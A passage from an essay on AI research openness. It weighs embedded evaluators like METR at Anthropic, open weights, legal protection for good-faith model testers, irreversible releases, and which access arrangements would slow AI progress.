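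These fears have some basis. An evaluator who has seen a cheaper training method can describe it to the next lab in a sentence. Using the more optimistic of Conjecture's figures, if each of six visitors has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all six do is 94 percent. But banning evaluators from working at two labs would also prevent them from comparing the labs, which is one of the main things a lab's own staff can't do.

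### Access by permission

Supporters of open science can accept that all this is useful and still deny that it is openness. On Polanyi's account, science works because people nobody chose can pick up a result and find an error in it or a new use for it. An evaluator examines only the questions in its agreement, and then its access ends. Irene Solaiman, who wrote up GPT-2's staged release in 2019 and is now Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. No one else can repeat an evaluator's work if its evidence stays secret.

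The evaluators also depend on the company they are judging. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, chiefly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that it has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence in print and takes no payment for its assessments, which is some evidence that it isn't too lenient. But the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

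Open weights remove some of this dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments that METR carried out in 2025 on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, while those on GPT and Claude models were partnerships. This is probably because the Chinese models had open weights. Open weights wouldn't have let METR read a lab's internal forecasts, however, or ask its researchers how much AI was helping them, because both required the lab's cooperation.

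Researchers who only use a company's public service need permission too. To find out whether a model will help with an attack, they have to ask it to, and that can break the terms of service. The company could close their accounts or threaten to sue, and a cautious university might stop the project before either happens. These risks are the argument for a law, or a binding promise from the company, that protects people who test models in good faith from such penalties if they follow certain rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first and leaving other users' data alone. OpenAI already claims a similar freedom for itself in its policy on other companies' software, which allows it in some circumstances to tell outsiders about a flaw without the vendor's consent.

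People who fear acceleration have little reason to oppose such protection, because showing that a model misbehaves rarely reveals how to train a better one. For the same reason, the protection would do little for people who want to study withheld methods, and it gives testers no access they don't already have. A stronger law could protect embedded evaluators who report a serious danger to a regulator even when their contracts forbid it, which would answer part of Gyges's complaint.

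### Releases that nobody can undo

Defenders of limited access have a good answer to the charge that it isn't openness, which is that a lab can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Shevlane describes AI systems as leaving the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Scientists treat them as research results, so anyone can download, copy and edit them, even though they are also working machines. When people are unsure whether a release is dangerous, it makes sense to start with limited access, because they can widen it later.

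The argument that publication can't be undone is most persuasive about weights and misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded a model can strip out its safeguards and keep it for good. It is weaker for a training method that rivals would find in four months anyway, since after that the earlier publication would make little difference. Secrecy also does some harm that can't be reversed. Research on Celera's genes still lagged years after the data became free, and some students who left the field because they lacked access won't come back.

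### Which arrangements would slow AI

Only the fixed delay is aimed directly at acceleration hazard, and it helps at most until it ends. Publishing a result without the method also keeps the method from rivals, but it reveals that there is something to find, so a lab that wanted to gain time would do better to say nothing. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months of seeing what it could do.

Structured access mainly defends against misuse, since the company can refuse dangerous requests. It also slows followers who would have adapted the weights if the company had released them. But a capable model can speed up AI research through an interface too, which is why Anthropic limited Fable 5.

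Embedded evaluators can make a promise to slow down believable, though their presence alone slows nothing. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedding them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". For the cheaper training method, a lab could set a publication date, let evaluators measure the saving in the meantime, and have them confirm that it was not using the method in its own frontier models. Rivals would then get the method late, outsiders would know that the claim was true, and the lab would gain no lead from withholding it. But the lab would also pay twice as much as necessary for training for six months, which is a strong incentive to use the method in its own models while keeping the rest of the plan.
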